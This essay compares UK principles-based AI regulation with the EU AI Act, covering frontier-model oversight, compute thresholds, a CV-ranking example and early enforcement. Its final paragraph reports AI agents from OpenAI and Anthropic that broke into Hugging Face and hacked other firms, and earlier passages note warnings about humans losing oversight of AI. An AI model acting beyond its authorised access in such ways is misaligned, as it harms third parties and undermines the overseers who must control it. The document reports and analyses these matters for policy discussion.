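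Black's compliance paradox starts from this kind of uncertainty. The Senior Managers Regime adds to it, because a manager may have to show "reasonable steps" to control a system whose results nobody in the firm can fully explain. In the paradox, firms become too cautious to innovate, but the evidence for this is weaker. About three-quarters of UK financial firms now use AI, some of them to process insurance claims and assess credit. The figure does not cover uses that firms considered and dropped, so they may still be cautious about the riskiest ones, but it does not suggest that broad duties have paralysed the industry.

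Firms may treat the examples of acceptable AI in the guidance that the committee wants as the only safe ones. A bank might then buy the credit model that most resembles an example instead of building a better one. The FCA can reduce this risk by working through cases with firms before it writes the guidance. Since 2025 it has let some firms test AI in live markets with its support, which resembles the repeated discussion that Black puts first among the practices of principles-based regulators.

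### Existing regulators or a new one

Other sectors have no regulator with a broad, enforceable duty, and much of the argument in Parliament has been over whether to create one. In June 2026 the House of Lords debated the case for an AI bill covering all sectors. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who has twice introduced a bill to set up an AI authority, opened the debate. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, defended the approach of the government he had served in. He wanted existing regulators to adopt principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

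The case for this position is good. A medicines regulator knows far more about hospitals than a new AI regulator would, and a hospital that already answers to several regulators gains little from another. Principles can also suit a technology that changes quickly. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reported that the House of Commons science committee agreed with the sector-by-sector approach in May 2024. But the committee told the next government to be ready to legislate, and thought the £10m for regulators' skills was clearly too little. Ford had given a similar warning about financial regulators.

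The Joint Committee on Human Rights took the opposite side from Lord Harper in September 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, and calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee had heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but the committee found that no single body coordinates the regulators. The white paper had promised central functions to help regulators work together, so this finding counts against how the government carried out its policy as much as against the policy itself.

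The committee also objected that companies that develop AI systems can pass liability on to the organisations that use them, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. A council that buys software to assess benefit claims, for instance, cannot retrain its underlying model. Regulating only the use of AI therefore puts the duty on the party with less control. The committee recommended an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and "principled and risk-based" regulation of others. These changes would bring the UK closer to the EU's AI Act.

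Ritchie makes a related argument from efficiency in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, and Ritchie wants his government to have a single regulator oversee the design of the underlying models, in addition to regulating their use. Ritchie expects this to reduce the overall burden of regulation. Kaplow's comparison of costs supports the idea where thousands of firms use the same model and would otherwise each have to check it for the same defect. The support is weaker where the harm depends on the user. A model that is safe in general may still discriminate once a lender adds its own data, and a model regulator could not have tested for that in advance.

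The government has so far continued to rely on existing regulators. It emphasised their role in its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Campaigners and experts accused the government of a "continued failure to deliver human rights-based AI regulation" in a joint letter that Open Rights Group (2026) published on 1 December. They had apparently drafted the letter before the reply appeared. In July, the new government broke up the department that wrote the white paper, and peers pressed ministers to explain what would happen to AI funding and strategy, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

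### The developers of the most powerful models

The UK has no dedicated regulator for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Data protection and competition law apply to them, but no regulator is responsible for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Relying on existing regulators leaves this gap, and better coordination among them would not fill it.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and that month's King's Speech, in which a government lists the laws it plans to pass, repeated the aim. No bill followed, and in January 2026 a peer complained in the Lords that the government had "stalled", according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. The Regulating for Growth Bill is not an AI statute, although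 some websites present it as one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

In the meantime the government has relied on the AI Security Institute, a state research body founded in 2023 that tests models with their developers' consent. The House of Commons business committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Developers do not have to show it new models before release or report incidents to it. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, nobody has to act on the institute's view.

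The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. For example, developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release, and nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable. The committee called for an AI Safety Bill, a regulator able to halt a model, and stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

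The committee's proposals mix principles and rules, much as Black recommends. A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm would be a principle, and it would cover unforeseen dangers. Compulsory incident reporting suits a bright-line rule. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already contains one, which would require operators of essential services to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. The power to halt a model would give a regulator a sanction to back up both principles and rules, which the 2023 principles lack.

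On 30 November Burnham responded with four more principles, proposed as guardrails for international agreement. He told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI, and the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the guardrails the same day. They say that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, under Britain's presidency. Business Quarter reports that he put this agreement ahead of a national AI bill, although he accepted that safeguards might have to start before the summit.

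An international agreement is attractive because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but it is slow to reach. The AI Security Institute had just warned Burnham, in a letter he read to the MPs, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Even with an agreement, each government would have to work out what "step in" means, and their versions could differ, as they did with the 2009 principles on bankers' pay.

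Much would still depend on developers' goodwill. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles a few days later. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles. Unlike the 2023 principles, they apply directly to developers, but the developers' commitment is again voluntary.

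On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a UK AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The worry is reasonable for a country that imports most of its AI, but a developer could withdraw over any national requirement it dislikes enough, whether a principle or a rule. The risk of withdrawal is therefore no reason to prefer the flexible approach.

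It is also hard to reconcile with the new clause that the government tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. For a developer, such a power may be less predictable than either a principle or a rule, because the developer has little evidence of what ministers expect until they use it.

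## The EU AI Act, its risk tiers and its open-ended duties

The EU's AI Act uses fairly specific rules to decide who has duties, but it words many of those duties as loosely as the FSA's requirement of "due skill, care and diligence". The Act is long and binding, and people who compare the UK with the EU usually describe it as rule-heavy. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, writes that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU "opted for binding rules instead". But a binding duty can still be a principle, as the FSA's Principles for Businesses were.

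### Who the Act covers

The Act sorts AI into classes, usually called risk tiers, and adds separate classes for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

| Class | How the Act defines it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | A list, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Nobody may sell or use them |
| High-risk systems | Two lists: AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and uses in eight areas such as hiring and policing | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy |
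| Systems that talk to people or generate content | A description of what the system does | Disclosure and labelling |
| General-purpose models | A description of what the model can do | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A presumption above 10^25 computing operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

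Developers of most other AI, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act. A developer can usually find a system's risk tier by checking a list. However, a system on the second high-risk list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The developer makes that judgement itself and has to document it.

Even the Act's bans can include principles. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, banned AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Developers therefore have to judge whether their safeguards are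 adequate rather than check them against a list.

### What high-risk developers must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. The risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions must be "acceptable". Training data must be "sufficiently representative". The system must be "sufficiently transparent" for its users to interpret the results, and people must be able to oversee it "effectively". It must also reach an "appropriate level of accuracy".

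None of these phrases comes with a number, so the developer has to work out which standard applies. A system that is right 90% of the time might be accurate enough to sort customer complaints but far too unreliable to detect tumours. Some duties are more exact. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, for example, and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days. But these duties mostly concern records and deadlines, and the Act sets out only principles for how safe or fair the system must be.

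### Who supplies the detail

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for each requirement. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard can thus turn the Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy into a set of measurements and test procedures. Developers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance some other way. If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

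The 2025 Code of Practice does a similar job for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The Commission promised signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty" in a press release that appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). But the Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council noted in 2026 that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

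The EU's legislators stated the aims, and standards committees, expert drafters, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office work out what those aims mean. This arrangement is polycentric in Black's sense, like the UK's approach, but breaching the EU's duties can lead to fines.

Standards committees are better suited to deciding how to measure a system's error rate, which engineers can agree on, than to deciding how many wrongly rejected job applicants are "acceptable." The second is a political question, and companies that sell AI have an interest in how a committee answers it.

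### The computing threshold

The Act's clearest bright-line rule is its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs while training a model. Developers can estimate this number before building a model, whereas nobody can measure how dangerous the model is before then. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

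Thresholds like this go out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. A model trained in 2026 could then match one that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 using only 2.5 × 10^24, and would fall below the threshold although it was no less dangerous. Cheaper hardware also lets more companies train models above the threshold, including some that are harmless and no longer remarkable.

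A developer can also stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations to stay under the limit, much as Black's stockbroker could bundle small orders to escape a deadline. The Act's preamble blocks some easy ways round the limit by counting the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. It does not count computing used after release, although a model can often do better by using more computing on each problem.

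The legislators expected some of these problems, so a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy and tool use are factors that "can be decisive".

The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. Under the text the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, such a change takes effect unless either institution objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

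This combination is close to what Black recommends, a rule backed by a principle that covers those the rule misses. But the threshold will probably matter more in practice than the discretion to designate models, because it applies automatically, while designation takes staff and evidence.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. The software is clearly high-risk under the EU AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act's exception for minor tasks does not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people.

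The company must assess the risks, check its training data for bias, and write technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendment, small firms are to get a simplified form for this documentation. The company must also design the tool to keep logs and to let a recruiter understand and override the ranking. It then checks that the tool meets the requirements, a step called a conformity assessment, which for hiring tools involves no outside inspector. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. Employers who use the tool must tell applicants about it and assign a trained person to oversee it.

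It is hard to say how fair the ranking must be, because the Act requires "appropriate measures" against bias but does not set an acceptable gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool shortlists 200 men and 140 women. The women's success rate is 70% of the men's. The tool would fail the numerical test in American federal guidelines from 1978, which treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. A European standard could specify how to measure the gap, but standards bodies may be reluctant to decide how large a gap is lawful.

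In the UK, the company needs no classification, certificate or registration. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* pairs the Act with the UK's AI principles, but older laws matter more for this tool. Under the Equality Act 2010, the gap between men and women could be indirect discrimination unless the employer shows that the ranking is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. A rejected applicant would normally bring that claim against the employer, not the software company.

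UK data protection law requires the employer to assess the risks to applicants and explain how it uses their data. An applicant rejected without meaningful human involvement can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Guidance supplies some of the detail. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made nearly 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names.

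The EU developer therefore knows before launch which class its tool is in, what paperwork it needs and when the duties begin. The UK developer knows it can launch without approval and that its customers will bear most of the legal risk. It does not know what guarantees those customers will demand or how a tribunal will view the ranking. Neither developer knows how large a gap between men and women the law will allow.

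The Act applies alongside European discrimination and data protection law, which resembles the UK's. It mainly adds duties for the developer, who can retrain the model. These duties address a complaint by the UK's human rights committee that developers pass liability on to organisations less able to prevent harm.

The developer can still delay these duties by launching early. High-risk duties for tools like this begin on 2 December 2027, and a system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities use the system, the exemption ends in August 2030. Releasing a tool in November 2027 and leaving its design unchanged to avoid the duties would be a form of creative compliance. But software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on what counts as a "significant" change.

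### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment tool, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026, and it became law on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. For AI built into regulated products, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

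The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for enforcement. Industry had also lobbied for a delay, and the amendment describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected".

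The more specific parts of the Act largely kept to their timetable. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed that August, a few weeks after the Code appeared. The EU postponed the duties whose meaning depended on standards that did not yet exist, so the delay does not prove that detailed rules are too slow for AI.

The Act's weakness is that it combines open-ended duties with approval before sale, then leaves the details to bodies that may miss their deadlines. A developer has to declare that its system complies before selling it, and for some products an outside body has to certify this. A company can hardly certify "appropriate" accuracy if nobody has settled how to measure it. The FSA could fine Citigroup for lack of care without waiting for a technical standard on what care meant because it judged the bank afterwards, so vague wording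 alone does not explain the delay under the Act.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to let the duties start without them or postpone a second time.

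The Act's duties are enforceable, unlike the UK's AI principles, and companies get one law, with one list of high-risk uses, instead of 27 national laws. These advantages particularly help small companies that sell across borders. But the Act is much clearer about who has duties than about how to fulfil them. Equal treatment also depends on national authorities interpreting "appropriate" in the same way, and many states were slow even to nominate a contact point. The amendment reduces this problem for some systems by making the AI Office the sole supervisor where one company builds both the general-purpose model and the system based on it.

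### Starting with principles and adding rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose that regulators of the most capable models begin with broad requirements, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, and supervise developers closely. Regulators would then replace more of the principles with rules as knowledge improves. The proposal assumes that developers know more than regulators about making models safe but have commercial reasons to do too little, and that regulators can judge a safety plan more easily than they can write one.

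They reviewed nine safety practices and thought some were ready for rules. In their view, requirements to report information about models could already be specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Requirements to test for dangerous abilities should stay loosely defined, because the methods were "more art than science" and a company's own staff know best how to draw out what its model can do. They placed security requirements between these two.

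The idea is sensible, but it assumes that knowledge about safety will improve faster than the models change. If each generation of models makes the previous tests obsolete, regulators may never be ready to write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues also note that American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with concrete rules and later modifying them with a more principles-based approach.

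The Code of Practice follows much of their advice. It sets exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure. It leaves the harder question of how much risk is acceptable to each developer, which must write its own criteria and explain them to the AI Office. This form of meta-regulation works only if the AI Office can tell a good safety plan from a bad one.

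The EU departed from Schuett and colleagues' proposal for close oversight from the start, under which some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

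The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people worked on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. Schuett and colleagues had called for governments to build regulators' expertise "urgently", because otherwise developers' own policies would go unchallenged.

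The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had received requests by 1 September. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the voluntary Code is already becoming the standard for everyone, including those who refused to sign. That would be an early case of the hardening that Black described, and it would come from supervision rather than a change in the law.

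The Act's first real test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked other firms, though lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. The duties on general-purpose models apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market. If an unreleased research model causes the damage, the company's lawyers can argue that the Act does not cover the model, and the AI Office might never get to assess whether the safeguards were adequate.
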